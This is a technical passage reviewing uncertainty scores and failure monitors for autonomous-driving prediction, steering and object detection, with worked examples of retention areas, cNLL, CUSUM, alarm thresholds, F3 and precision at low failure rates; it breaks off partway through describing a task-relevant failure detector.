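The first error measure is weighted ADE, the sum of the five paths' ADEs, each multiplied by that path's confidence. The cloning ensemble's mean weighted ADE is 1.082 m on the full evaluation set, and the area under its retention curve is 0.258. The difference between these two numbers does not mean that the score removes three quarters of the error.

Malinin and colleagues replace removed predictions with the ground truth, so the error falls to zero in a straight line even when predictions are removed in random order. The area under that line is half the starting error, or 0.541. Removing predictions in the order given by the uncertainty score reduces the area by 52 percent compared with random order.

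| Predictor | Mean weighted ADE (m) | Area, random order | Area, by uncertainty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, one network | 1.164 | 0.582 | 0.293 | 0.50 |
| Cloning, five networks | 1.082 | 0.541 | 0.258 | 0.48 |
| Imitative, one network | 1.618 | 0.809 | 0.458 | 0.57 |
| Imitative, five networks | 1.490 | 0.745 | 0.411 | 0.55 |

The ratio is only a rough guide to ranking quality, since the lowest area any score could reach also varies between predictors. An ensemble of five cloning networks has an area 12 percent smaller than a single network's, and the ratio still shows that more than half of that reduction comes from better forecasts rather than better ranking.

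### A larger ensemble helps one model and not the other

Weighted ADE can rate a correct forecast at a T-junction no better than an impossible one. Suppose a car is equally likely to end up 10 m to the left or 10 m to the right. A forecast that lists both positions with confidence 0.5 has a weighted error of 10 m whichever way the car turns, because half of the weight is on the position 20 m away. A single prediction straight down the middle, where no car will go, also has an error of 10 m.

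Malinin and colleagues therefore introduced a likelihood-based error, the corrected negative log-likelihood (cNLL):

cNLL = −ln [ Σ c × Π N(true position; predicted position, 1) ] − T × ln 2π

The sum runs over the predicted paths, c is a path's confidence, and the product runs over the T steps. Each predicted position is the center of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the last term makes the lowest possible value zero. In the example, which has only one position to predict, the two-way forecast gets an error of 0.69 and the path down the middle gets 50. Distances are squared, so large misses dominate. A single path has a cNLL of 12.5 if it is off by 1 m at all 25 steps, and 1,250 if it is off by 10 m.

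On this measure, going from one network to five improved the cloning model's retention area from 12.91 to 10.57 but worsened the imitative model's from 14.32 to 15.16. Average errors changed in the same directions but proportionally much less (67.93 to 65.20 for cloning, 55.60 to 56.73 for the imitative model), so most of the change in retention area came from the ranking. The imitative model is more accurate by cNLL but has a larger retention area, which Malinin and colleagues take as strong evidence that the cloning model's uncertainty is more informative.

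The Shifts paper does not explain why more networks made the imitative model's ranking worse. It does suggest that this model generates more varied paths, which cover the possibilities well at a junction but are needlessly complicated on a simple road. If so, the extra variation could also make easy requests look hard.

The cloning model may not have needed an ensemble either. The researchers also tried dropout at test time, which switches off random parts of a network for each trajectory it generates. A single cloning network with dropout reached an area of 10.22, slightly better than five ordinary networks. Five networks with dropout reached 10.41. The motion-prediction results have one value per configuration and no spread across random starts, so differences of a few tenths may be noise.

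### A new city barely changes the score

The cloning ensemble's weighted ADE rose 26 percent, from 1.028 m in Moscow to 1.299 m in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, but its uncertainty scores barely changed. Malinin and colleagues measured this with an AUROC that treats shifted requests, instead of failures, as the class to detect. It ranged from 0.492 to 0.528 across both baselines, with one network or five, on the development and evaluation sets. The lowest value came from the cloning ensemble on the development set, where uncertainty was slightly higher for familiar scenes than for unfamiliar ones.

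Their tentative explanation is that data uncertainty is high everywhere. Moscow also has junctions and lane changes, and the difference between a parked car and a turning one is far larger than any average difference between two cities. This is plausible, but a second cause is probably that the score does not isolate model uncertainty.

A weather task in the same benchmark supports this. The researchers predicted precipitation with ensembles of ten decision-tree models and tested them in climates and months outside the training data. Mutual information, which measures model uncertainty, detected the shifted data with an AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.668 for total entropy. Total entropy was slightly better at detecting prediction errors. Shao and colleagues saw a similar difference between the two measures at their second intersection, where mutual information rose and total entropy fell.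 Malinin and colleagues tested only the combined score on the driving task.

Recognizing a new city is also a different task from recognizing a bad forecast, and in this dataset new cities and bad forecasts overlap little. The averages imply that shifted scenes make up about one fifth of the evaluation requests and account for about 24 percent of the total weighted error, with the rest coming from Moscow.

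A perfect novelty detector would flag every request from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor before any from Moscow. If the order within each group were random, its retention area with the cloning ensemble's errors would be 0.519, only slightly better than the 0.541 of a fully random order. The actual uncertainty score reaches 0.258, even though it is nearly useless for detecting novelty. A car driving straight down an empty road is easy to predict even in an unfamiliar city like Ann Arbor, and a sudden lane change is hard to predict even in Moscow, which is familiar.

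### One module for novelty, another for error

Several groups have since worked on the same data, including Kose and colleagues at Intel, who tested their training loss on it. In *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) attached two small modules to one predictor instead of relying on a single score. The predictor, adapted from the HiVT network, encodes each road user and its surroundings within 50 m as a vector of 128 numbers. The researchers trained it first and then froze it, so the modules cannot affect its forecasts.

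The novelty module fits a mixture of six bell curves to the vectors of the Moscow training scenes. Its score for a new vector h is

novelty = −log Σ φ × N(h; μ, Σ)

where φ, μ and Σ are the weight, center and covariance of each bell curve. The score is high where training vectors were sparse. The error module is a three-layer network that takes the same vector and learns to predict the logarithm of the weighted ADE. Together the modules add 0.14 ms per forecast, or about 5 percent of the running time, while an ensemble of five predictors would add 400 percent.

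| Score, all on the HiVT-based predictor | AUROC for shifted scenes | Area for weighted ADE |
|---|---|---|
| Average path confidence, as in the baselines | 0.546 | 0.440 |
| Likelihood under the predictor's own distribution | 0.503 | 0.244 |
| Variance of a Gaussian process | 0.526 | 0.265 |
| Error module | 0.523 | 0.232 |
| Novelty module | 0.568 | 0.440 |
| Random order | 0.500 | 0.536 |
| True error (best possible) | – | 0.190 |

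The error module closes 88 percent of the gap between random order and the best possible area, and the novelty module 28 percent. Neither figure can be compared with the Tsinghua improvement scores. Wiederer and colleagues describe averaging over the samples that remain, but their value for random order is exactly half the predictor's mean error of 1.072 m, which is consistent with the replacement method of Malinin and colleagues.

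An error module trained in Moscow ranked errors almost as well in a new city as in Moscow. Its area was 0.222 in Moscow and 0.272 on the shifted scenes, but the errors were also larger there. The areas were 43 percent of the random-order area in Moscow and 44 percent on the shifted scenes.

The error ranking remained about as useful in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor as in Moscow, which somewhat weakens the case for the novelty module. Wiederer and colleagues argue that a planner should treat a novel scene carefully even when the estimated error is low. That is sensible in principle, since nobody can check the estimate in advance. The module might also help more under a larger shift, because Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor both have right-hand traffic and Yandex recorded both with its own fleet.

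The novelty module is also still weak at telling shifted requests from Moscow ones. A threshold that catches 80 percent of the shifted requests would also flag about 73 percent of the Moscow ones, by the same bell-curve conversion used for the Tsinghua AUROC.

### Forecasting the past

A more recent method, from *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026), improves on that considerably. It relies on the idea that a network's training loss should behave differently in unfamiliar scenes. The loss compares a forecast with what happened, but the car needs the warning beforehand, so the method makes the network forecast movement that the car has already observed.

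They split the 25 observed positions into the first 12 and the last 13, and stretch each part to 25 points by interpolation. The frozen encoder from the 2023 study processes the first part together with the map, and a new decoder learns to forecast the second part. Since the second part is already known, the loss is available immediately. The score is the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the inputs of the decoder's last layer:

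score = ‖∂L / ∂h‖

Here L is the loss and h stands for those inputs. The gradient measures how sharply the loss changes with the decoder's internal representation.

On the Shifts evaluation set, the score reached an AUROC of 0.710 for shifted scenes, compared with 0.568 for the novelty module of 2023. A variant of the 2023 predictor with a fixed spread had reached 0.593, so the gain over earlier work is a little smaller than in the paper's comparison. Using the loss as the score gave 0.510. The choice of layer also matters, as the gradient at the encoder's output gave 0.602 and the gradient over all parameters gave 0.587.

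A one-dimensional bell curve shows how a loss and its gradient can rank forecasts so differently. For an error e and a predicted spread σ, the loss is e²/2σ² + ln σ, leaving out a constant, and its gradient with respect to the predicted position has size e/σ². An error of 1 m with a spread of 1 m gives a loss of 0.5 and a gradient of 1. An error of 0.1 m with a spread of 0.1 m gives a loss of −1.8 and a gradient of 10. A precise forecast that is slightly off can therefore have a low loss but a large gradient.

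This sensitivity may help detect unfamiliar motion, but it may also pick up other differences between the recordings, such as differences in sensor noise or in the share of vehicles that barely move. The published tests do not separate these causes.

Even a score of 0.710 would produce many false alarms on single requests. By the same conversion, catching 80 percent of the shifted requests would mean flagging about 52 percent of the familiar ones. If one request in five is shifted, as in this evaluation set, only about 28 percent of the flags would be correct.

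De Vita and colleagues also tested the method on Argoverse, a public dataset of US driving, after removing one kind of behavior from the training data. The AUROC was 0.713 when they left out right turns, 0.703 for left turns and 0.792 for fast driving. But the unfamiliar trajectories often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the reverse of the pattern on Shifts, and results varied more between runs. The researchers suspect that training did not converge properly after they had removed so much data. Whatever the cause, an engineer cannot set a threshold without knowing in advance whether high or low values indicate an unfamiliar trajectory.

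They did not test whether the score ranks forecast errors on Shifts, so the 0.710 applies only to novelty. Their closest test of failure detection was in a simple traffic simulator, where they monitored a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning. They trained the monitor on 10,000 collision-free episodes, then tested it on 1,000 safe episodes and 1,000 that ended in a collision, taking the score one second before impact.

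| Task | Gradient score | Autoencoder | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Intersection | 0.961 | 0.643 | 0.679 |
| Roundabout | 0.958 | 0.851 | 0.911 |

An autoencoder is a network that compresses and reconstructs a path, and an isolation forest scores a point by how easily random splits of the data separate it from the rest. The gradient score leads by a wide margin at the intersection, but half of the test episodes end in a crash and simulated traffic is much more regular than city traffic, so false alarms would be a far bigger problem on the road. Researchers have also tried novelty scores on end-to-end planners, which turn sensor data directly into a path.

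### Detecting a change from a stream of errors

A weak novelty score can become useful when averaged over many requests, because a new city stays new for the whole drive, whereas a bad forecast concerns one vehicle for a few seconds. Under the bell-curve assumption, averaging the scores of ten independent requests would raise an AUROC of 0.71 to about 0.96. Requests from the same street are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

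Quickest change detection is a branch of statistics for accumulating such evidence. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applies it to motion prediction, treating forecast errors as a stream whose distribution changes at an unknown moment. The car can measure its actual errors once the other vehicle has moved, so the method needs no uncertainty score.

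The classic algorithm is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ln [g(ε_t) / f(ε_t)])

Here ε_t is the latest error, f is the distribution of errors in familiar conditions and g is the distribution in unfamiliar ones. Errors more probable under g raise the sum, and errors more probable under f lower it, though never below zero. The alarm goes off when the sum reaches a threshold b.

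In an invented example, f has a mean of 1 m and g a mean of 2 m, both with a standard deviation of 1 m. The logarithm then simplifies to the error minus 1.5. The car enters an unfamiliar place at step 3.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (m) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Added to the sum | −1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

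The alarm goes off at step 4 with a threshold of 2 and at step 6 with a threshold of 4. The lower threshold is faster, but two consecutive 3 m errors on a familiar street would also set off the alarm.

Researchers in this field measure the two sides of the trade-off as detection delay and mean time to false alarm, the average number of steps before an alarm when nothing has changed. They set a tolerable level of false alarms and look for the method with the shortest delay. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) notes that stricter control of false alarms often means a longer delay. At five steps per second, a mean time to false alarm of 1,000 steps means one false alarm every 3 minutes and 20 seconds on average.

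Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that even in familiar traffic, real prediction errors fall into a low-error and a high-error group rather than following one stable distribution, and that a drive switches between the two. The high-error group made up 5.9 percent of the errors for the predictor GRIP++ on NGSIM, a highway dataset, but 42.3 percent for another predictor, FQA, on the urban dataset ApolloScape. An alarm threshold suited to the highway would trigger repeatedly in ordinary city traffic.

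Guo and Su's version of CUSUM therefore adapts by assigning each new error to the more probable group and setting the threshold according to how much recent errors in that group have varied. When g, the distribution of errors in unfamiliar conditions, is unknown, the method uses the familiar distribution shifted upward by a fixed amount. Guo and Su tested it on ApolloScape, NGSIM and nuScenes, but not on Shifts, and report faster detection with fewer false alarms than non-adaptive versions.

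A monitor of this kind raises no alarm in a new city where the predictor still works well, which is usually what a planner needs. However, it can respond only after errors appear. The full error of a five-second forecast is known only after five seconds, by which time a car at 50 km/h has traveled 69 m. The monitor can warn the planner about later forecasts, but catching the first bad one requires a score that is available before the outcome, such as the error estimate of Wiederer and colleagues.

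## Setting the alarm threshold for a simulated car and an object detector

An AUROC or a retention curve shows how well a score ranks failures, but a car needs one fixed threshold, chosen before the failures happen. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, chose the threshold from recordings of normal driving and got one of the most favorable results for uncertainty as a warning. Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection*, based it instead on a limit for the errors they were willing to accept.

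### A network that steers from camera images

Grewal and colleagues monitored DAVE-2, a small NVIDIA network that turns a front-camera image directly into a steering angle. It learns by imitating a human driver. In the tests, it drove around tracks in the Udacity simulator at a constant 30 mph, and its only task was to stay on the road.

A failure here means the car leaves the road, so there is no error limit for single outputs. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, explain why a limit would be hard to set. Nobody knows the best steering angle for a new scene, the same bend may call for different angles at different speeds, and one poor angle often does no harm, though a run of them can take the car off the road.

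Grewal and colleagues compared two ways of scoring uncertainty for each camera frame. One is Monte Carlo dropout, which Malinin and colleagues also tried and which needs only one network. Engineers normally use dropout only during training, to stop a network from memorizing its examples. Here it stays on while the car drives, and the network processes each image many times, giving a slightly different steering angle each time. The average of these angles is the steering command, and their variance is the uncertainty score.

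Suppose five passes on a clear road give 3, 4, 3, 2 and 3 degrees. The average is 3 and the variance is 0.4. In heavy snow the passes might give −4, 8, 3, 10 and −2 degrees. The average is still 3, so the car steers as before, but the variance is 29.6.

The other method is a deep ensemble, which uses the variance between the predictions of separately trained networks. DAVE-2 outputs one steering angle and no probabilities, so in both methods the variance mainly measures model uncertainty.

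### A threshold from sunny laps

The researchers first recorded scores on laps in sunny weather, the condition the networks were trained in. They cut the recordings into one-second windows and kept the highest score in each. They then fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to these scores and set the threshold so that a chosen share of the curve lies above it. That share is the expected false-alarm rate in normal driving. Nobody can collect a representative sample of failures in advance, so the procedure's main advantage is that it needs no examples of failure.

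Stocco and Calzana introduced this rule for SelfOracle, an earlier monitor. In their worked example, the fitted curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, which gives an average score of 0.038. The thresholds below are calculated from that curve, and the last column assumes one-second windows.

| Accepted false-alarm rate | Threshold | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.056 | 20 seconds |
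| 1% | 0.065 | 100 seconds |
| 0.1% | 0.076 | 17 minutes |

Raising the threshold by about a third cuts the expected false alarms by a factor of fifty, if the curve is accurate at thresholds that high. Grewal and colleagues tried false-alarm rates down to 0.001 percent, or one in 100,000, but they had only one sunny lap for each of their three test sets. A lap is about 5,500 frames, or about eight minutes, and contains roughly 500 windows, which is too few to check even a rate of one in 1,000.

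SelfOracle's results show that a good ranking does not guarantee a good threshold. SelfOracle uses an autoencoder trained on camera images from sunny driving. Its score is the average squared pixel difference between an image and its reconstruction, which should rise when the scene is unfamiliar. Stocco and Calzana tested several kinds of reconstruction network with three driving networks in 72 simulations, most of them in changing light, rain, snow or fog.

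| Reconstruction network | AUROC | Accepted rate | Failures caught | False alarms, sunny | False alarms, altered conditions | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.924 | 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.924 | 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |
| Recurrent network | 0.915 | 5% | 10% | 0% | 0.7% | 31% |
| Recurrent network | 0.915 | 1% | 3.5% | 0% | 0.2% | 33% |

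The two networks rank failures almost equally well, but under the same rule for setting the alarm threshold, the recurrent network catches 10 percent of failures and the other catches 77 percent. The recurrent network never raised a false alarm in sunny driving, so its threshold was too high. A lower threshold would have caught far more failures, but the sunny laps alone were not enough to determine how much lower it should be.

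The accepted false-alarm rate also applies only to normal driving. In altered weather, the variational autoencoder raised false alarms in 11.9 percent of the windows in which nothing went wrong, more than twice the rate its threshold was set to allow. In their introduction, Stocco and Calzana report the 77 percent detection rate alongside a false-alarm rate of 1 percent in normal conditions, but the measured false-alarm rate at the setting that produced that detection rate was 4.6 percent.

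### 265 failures, up to three seconds ahead

Grewal and colleagues took their test drives from earlier work: more than 70 simulations with 265 failures. One group had extreme weather and light, such as snow at night. Another had light to heavy rain, fog or snow, with no change in daylight. The third used "mutants", copies of DAVE-2 with deliberate faults such as wrongly labelled training data or a badly chosen learning rate, which drove in sunshine but still sometimes went off the road.

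For each failure, the researchers checked whether the score passed the threshold in a detection window one, two or three seconds before the car left the road. They counted an alarm in that window as a correct warning and the absence of one as a missed failure. At 30 mph the car covers about 40 m in three seconds, which earlier work in this simulator had found to be enough to avoid going off the road.

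The two uncertainty methods were compared with SelfOracle and with ThirdEye, a monitor that Stocco, Nunes and colleagues presented in *ThirdEye* (2022). ThirdEye maps how strongly each pixel of the camera image influences the steering angle. On a clear road the influential pixels lie along the lane edges, but before a failure many are in the background. The monitor turns this map into a score, for instance by measuring how much it changes from one frame to the next.

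In the next table, recall is the share of failures caught and precision is the share of alarms that were right. All values are averages over the three test groups and the three detection windows.

| Method | Accepted rate | Recall | Precision | False alarms per 100 alarms | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 0.1% | 94% | 96% | 4 | 94% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.1% | 96% | 79% | 21 | 92% |
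| Ensemble of 5 | 0.1% | 94% | 78% | 22 | 90% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 passes | 1% | 92% | 37% | 63 | 76% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 128 passes | 1% | 88% | 36% | 64 | 74% |
| SelfOracle | 1% | 79% | 60% | 40 | 75% |
| ThirdEye | 5% | 88% | 24% | 76 | 66% |

An ensemble of five is also fast here, taking 2.5 ms per image, compared with 13.6 ms for 32 dropout passes and 12.8 ms for SelfOracle. But each copy of DAVE-2 takes up less than 5 MB, and five copies of a large driving model would be much more demanding to run.

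The accepted rates differ because the researchers tried five for each method and reported the one with the best F3 on the test failures. An engineer who sets a threshold before the failures happen cannot choose the rate this way. The choice probably matters little for the ensembles, which did well at all five rates, but Monte Carlo dropout did well only at 5 and 1 percent.

Recall also falls when the warning must come earlier, which the averages don't show. For the ensemble of 50, recall over all groups fell from 100 percent at one second ahead to 84 percent at three. If the car needs three seconds, about one failure in six comes without a usable warning. At three seconds, the ensemble still caught every failure in extreme weather, but only 70 percent in moderate weather.

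The precision of 96 percent is less certain than the recall. Grewal and colleagues define false alarms as alarms on the sunny laps, but they also describe precision as measured in anomalous conditions. If the false alarms came from the sunny laps, a rate of 0.1 percent over 500 windows would produce an average of half a false alarm per lap. More than half of those laps would have none, so perfect precision on a lap shows little.

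Which of the two older monitors performs better depends on details of the evaluation. Stocco and colleagues reported F3 scores of 85 percent for ThirdEye and 57 percent for SelfOracle. When Grewal and colleagues ran both again, SelfOracle scored 75 percent and ThirdEye 66. They matched the windows to each recording's frame rate instead of using a fixed 15 frames, and chose a separate threshold for each monitor. The earlier figures may also contain an error. SelfOracle's precision of 23 percent and recall of 87 percent in extreme weather would ordinarily give an F3 near 68 percent, but the published value is 33. With 68 in its place, SelfOracle's overall score would have been about 69 percent, still behind ThirdEye.

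### Why F3 forgives false alarms

The F-score combines precision P and recall R into one number. A parameter β sets how much more recall counts:

F_β = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

F1 treats the two equally. With β = 3 the formula becomes

F3 = 10 × P × R / (9 × P + R)

and in terms of counts it is

F3 = 10 × caught / (10 × caught + 9 × missed + false alarms)

so one missed failure lowers the score as much as nine false alarms. Grewal and colleagues chose this weighting because a missed failure can mean a crash, whereas they expect a false alarm to cost relatively little.

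A monitor that catches every failure has an F3 of 91 percent when half its alarms are false, while one that raises no false alarms but catches only half the failures has an F3 of 53 percent. On the mutants, Monte Carlo dropout reached an F3 of 90 percent with a precision of only 63 percent.

The choice of β changes how the methods compare. Monte Carlo dropout with 32 passes and SelfOracle are nearly tied on F3, at 76 and 75 percent. On F1, calculated from their average precision and recall, SelfOracle would lead by about 68 to 53 percent, because dropout's alarms are false much more often. The large ensemble scores about 95 percent on F1 too, so its lead does not depend on F3's lighter penalty for false alarms.

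The nine-to-one ratio is a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. It may be reasonable for a monitor that alerts an attentive driver, but it is harder to defend if every alarm makes the car brake or stop in traffic.

### What one simulator can show

The failures in these tests have causes that are fairly easy to see in an image, such as snow at night, which looks very different from a sunny training lap. There is also little data uncertainty, since the road goes only one way and no other driver has a decision to make. This task therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a flag can warn of a wrong guess at a T-junction.

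The mut ​drives came from existing recordings, and Grewal and colleagues trained new copies of DAVE-2 for their ensembles, so healthy networks seem to have scored images from a car that a faulty network was steering. As the car drifts toward the edge of the road, the view becomes one that rarely occurs in good driving, and healthy networks may disagree about it. Their disagreement is a useful warning, but it doesn't measure the faulty network's own uncertainty. The mutants may therefore be a less tough test than the normal weather and the fault inside the network suggest.

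Stocco and Calzana noticed another sign that their monitor partly detects conditions rather than coming failures. Its performance hardly fell as they moved the prediction back to six seconds before the event. They suspected that their experimental design was the cause, because rain, fog or darkness builds up gradually in it and the images are already abnormal long before the car goes off the road.

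Whether a failure happens can depend on the simulator. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), DAVE-2 occasionally moved into the left lane in the BeamNG simulator on road segments shorter than 15 m that led into a left turn, and then failed. In the other simulators, it stayed in its lane on such segments.

No direct replication of the 2024 result seems to have appeared by October 2026, but some newer tests on other driving tasks are similar enough to compare. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) applies Monte Carlo dropout to 113,000 simulated drives among other vehicles and counts a collision, leaving the road or not finishing as a failure. The failure rate rises steadily with uncertainty, from 1.01 percent in the least uncertain tenth of drives to 14.96 percent in the most uncertain tenth. Uncertainty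 clearly ranks the drives by risk, but about 85 percent of alarms would be false if the threshold were set to flag the most uncertain tenth.

Results on end-to-end planners are weaker. In *Centaur* (2025), the best of several uncertainty measures caught 62.8 percent of failures, and switching to a fallback whenever uncertainty was high noticeably lowered the overall driving score. In *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), SelfOracle, used as a baseline, flagged only one or two of 15 unsafe plans, depending on the autoencoder. The plans came from a newer kind of model that also states its reasoning in words, and a plan can be unsafe even when the image is not unusual.

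*AutoAgent0* (2026) reserves 40 routes for calibration and excludes them from the comparison, so the threshold is not chosen on the test cases. Its monitor intervenes only after three high-risk updates in a row, and stops intervening only after five low-risk ones. If each update independently had a 1-in-20 chance of being falsely high, three in a row would occur about once in 8,000 tries. Successive camera frames are nearly identical, however, so the real reduction in false alarms is much smaller. Waiting for three updates also uses up some of the warning time.

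### Budgets for an object detector

Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues studied perception, the step before prediction. Their detector, EfficientDet-D0, draws boxes around cars, pedestrians and other objects in a camera image and assigns each one a class. A detection is correct if the class is right and the box overlaps the true box enough, and otherwise it is false. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and most results are averages over minimum overlaps from 0.5 to 0.75.

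In this system, the detector flags and deletes every detection whose uncertainty exceeds the threshold. Deleting a false detection improves the output, but each false alarm deletes a correct detection, so a real car or pedestrian goes missing. The flag also cannot restore an object that the detector overlooked.

The researchers set the detector's threshold by limiting one kind of error and minimizing the other. In principle one would assign a penalty to each missed object and each false detection and minimize the total, but they consider those penalties too hard to determine. An engineer can require that at least 95 percent of correct detections be kept and then delete as many false ones as possible, or require that at least 95 percent of false detections be deleted and keep as many correct ones as possible. In both cases the threshold is taken from the ROC curve, which is also used to compute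 the AUROC, at the point that meets the limit with the least of the other error. Unlike the sunny-lap rule, this method needs labelled examples of failures.

The budget alone does not ensure that deletion helps. Let i be the share of correct detections that remain and m the share of false ones deleted. The researchers derive two minimum conditions:

1 − i ≤ m

(1 − i) × (false + correct + missing) ≤ m × false

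where the words in the second line stand for the counts before any deletion. The first condition keeps precision from falling and only requires that the flag delete a larger share of false detections than of correct ones. Any score better than chance can meet it. The second keeps F1 from falling and is much stricter, because it depends on how many false detections there are.

The detector does very well on KITTI, a set of clean daytime-style driving images, with about 2 false detections for every 100 correct ones. With 1,000 correct detections, 20 false ones and a 5 percent loss, the left side of the second condition is at least 0.05 × 1,020 = 51. The right side cannot exceed 20, even if the flag deletes every false detection, so the condition fails. On BDD100K, which has varied weather and times of day, the detector made about 31 false detections per 100 correct ones, and the condition can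 be met. In the experiments, both conditions held on BDD100K with a required overlap below 0.5, but on KITTI only at 0.8, where many more boxes count as false.

The third dataset, CODA, contains unusual road scenes. The researchers tested the detector trained on BDD100K on these scenes without retraining it. The table gives the share of false detections removed when 95 percent of correct detections had to be kept.

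| Dataset | Uncertainty scores added with equal weight | With optimized weights |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 68% | 72% |
| BDD100K | 32% | 38% |
| CODA | 41% | 46% |

The scores were the entropy of the class probabilities and the data and model uncertainties in the box's position. Preparing these scores mattered more than weighting them. Without calibration, and without dividing the position uncertainties by the size of the box, the flag removed at most 15 percent of false detections on KITTI and 2 percent on BDD100K. Dividing by size makes sense because five pixels of uncertainty is trivial for a nearby truck but serious for a distant pedestrian.

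The optimization gave model uncertainty a weight of 0.03 on KITTI and zero on BDD100K and CODA. This is nearly the opposite of the steering result, where disagreement between networks was the best warning. The researchers assume that most false detections come from noisy images rather than too little training data. That fits KITTI and BDD100K but is more surprising on CODA, where the scenes are unfamiliar. Leaving out model uncertainty also saves time, because the ten dropout passes used to estimate it raised the processing time from 35 to 190 ms per image.

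Requiring 98 percent of correct detections to be kept, rather than 95 percent, roughly halved the number of false detections deleted on all three datasets. The researchers mention that safety rules for automated driving might limit undetected objects to 1 percent, which would be stricter still. They also appear to have chosen the thresholds and measured the results on the same validation images, so the share of correct detections kept may differ on new images.

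The flag caught nearly twice as large a share of the false detections on KITTI as on BDD100K, but only about a third of its deletions on KITTI were right, compared with five sixths on BDD100K. The published percentages, averaged over the required overlaps, imply that about 30 of every 1,000 detections on KITTI were false. The flag deleted about 22 of them, along with 48 correct ones. On BDD100K, about 390 of every 1,000 were false, and the flag deleted 150 of them, along with 30 correct ones.

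### The same flag when failures are rare

The difference between KITTI and BDD100K follows from a general rule. If a share r of predictions fails, and a flag catches a share c of failures and wrongly marks a share f of correct predictions, then

share of flags that are right = r × c / [r × c + (1 − r) × f]

In the earlier example of a thousand predictions, the flag caught 70 percent of failures and wrongly marked 20 percent of correct predictions. The table shows the same flag applied to a million predictions at different failure rates.

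| Predictions that fail | Failures caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 70,000 | 180,000 | 28% |
| 1 in 100 | 7,000 | 198,000 | 3.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 700 | 199,800 | 0.35% |

The AUROC is 0.75 in every row, but at one failure in 1,000 there are about 285 false alarms for each correct one. F3 falls from 61 percent in the top row to 3 percent in the bottom row, even though it gives false alarms little weight. A high F3 on a test set full of failures, such as the steering recordings, therefore cannot hold in ordinary driving unless false alarms are extremely rare.

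SelfOracle, for example, caught 77 percent of failures at its 5 percent setting and raised false alarms in 4.6 percent of sunny windows. If one window in 1,000 came before a failure, only about 1.6 percent of its alarms would precede one.

If one prediction in 1,000 fails, the flag in the table would have to mark only 0.18 percent of correct predictions, instead of 20 percent, and still catch 70 percent of failures for 28 percent of its alarms to be right. Even that rate may be too high, because a predictor that forecasts one vehicle's path five times a second makes 18,000 forecasts an hour. It would still raise about 32 false alarms an hour for that vehicle, though many would come in clusters. One way to lower the number is to count only errors that would change the car's own plan.

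The flag is still useful when failures are rare. If one prediction in 1,000 fails, the unflagged predictions fail at a rate of 0.04 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for all predictions. This is about as large a relative improvement as when one in ten fails. However, the flag marks a fifth of all predictions, and nearly all of these are false alarms. That would be acceptable if the planner responded to a flag by leaving slightly more room, but not if it stopped the car.

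## Flagging only the errors that matter to the planner

Many large forecast errors have no effect on the car's path. If a vehicle on the far side of a concrete barrier brakes unexpectedly, the forecast may be off by 15 m and the planner would still choose the same path. But a 1 m error in the forecast for a merging car can cause a collision in a gap that seemed safe. A warning based only on the size of the error, or on the forecast's uncertainty, may flag the vehicle behind the barrier and miss the merging car.

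Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, built a detector for task-relevant failures, which are wrong forecasts that leave the automated car worse off. In their example, the predictor expects another car to stay in its lane, but the car turns. The detector should raise an alarm if that car turns into the automated car's lane, but an alarm would be useless if it turns away, even though the forecast is just as wrong.

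Later work supports the premise. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) found only a weak relationship between a predictor's ADE and how well the car drove. In *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024) ranked 96 simulated 20-second drives by ADE and by regret. Regret compares the plan the car carried out with the best plan it could have chosen if everyone else's behavior had been known in advance. The 20 or so worst drives on the two lists overlapped by only 35 percent, compared with about 21 percent expected by chance. In one drive with a high ADE, most of the error came from a distant vehicle that the predictor kept predicting would change lanes.

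### From forecast to planning cost

A planner compares possible paths with a cost function, a formula that gives worse outcomes higher numbers. The one that Farid and colleagues used adds up seven weighted terms: time to collision, distance to other road users, distance to the goal, distance from a reference path, speeding, discomfort and driving the wrong way along a lane. Their detector reuses this function:

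1. The predictor draws M possible trajectories for each road user. Most planners need these samples anyway.
2. The cost function turns each sample into a predicted cost for every future time step.
3. For each road user and time step, the detector sorts the M predicted costs from lowest to highest.
4. When that time step arrives, the car computes the actual cost from where everyone is now.
5. The detector raises a flag, and names the road user responsible, if

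actual cost ≥ predicted cost number M − n in the sorted list

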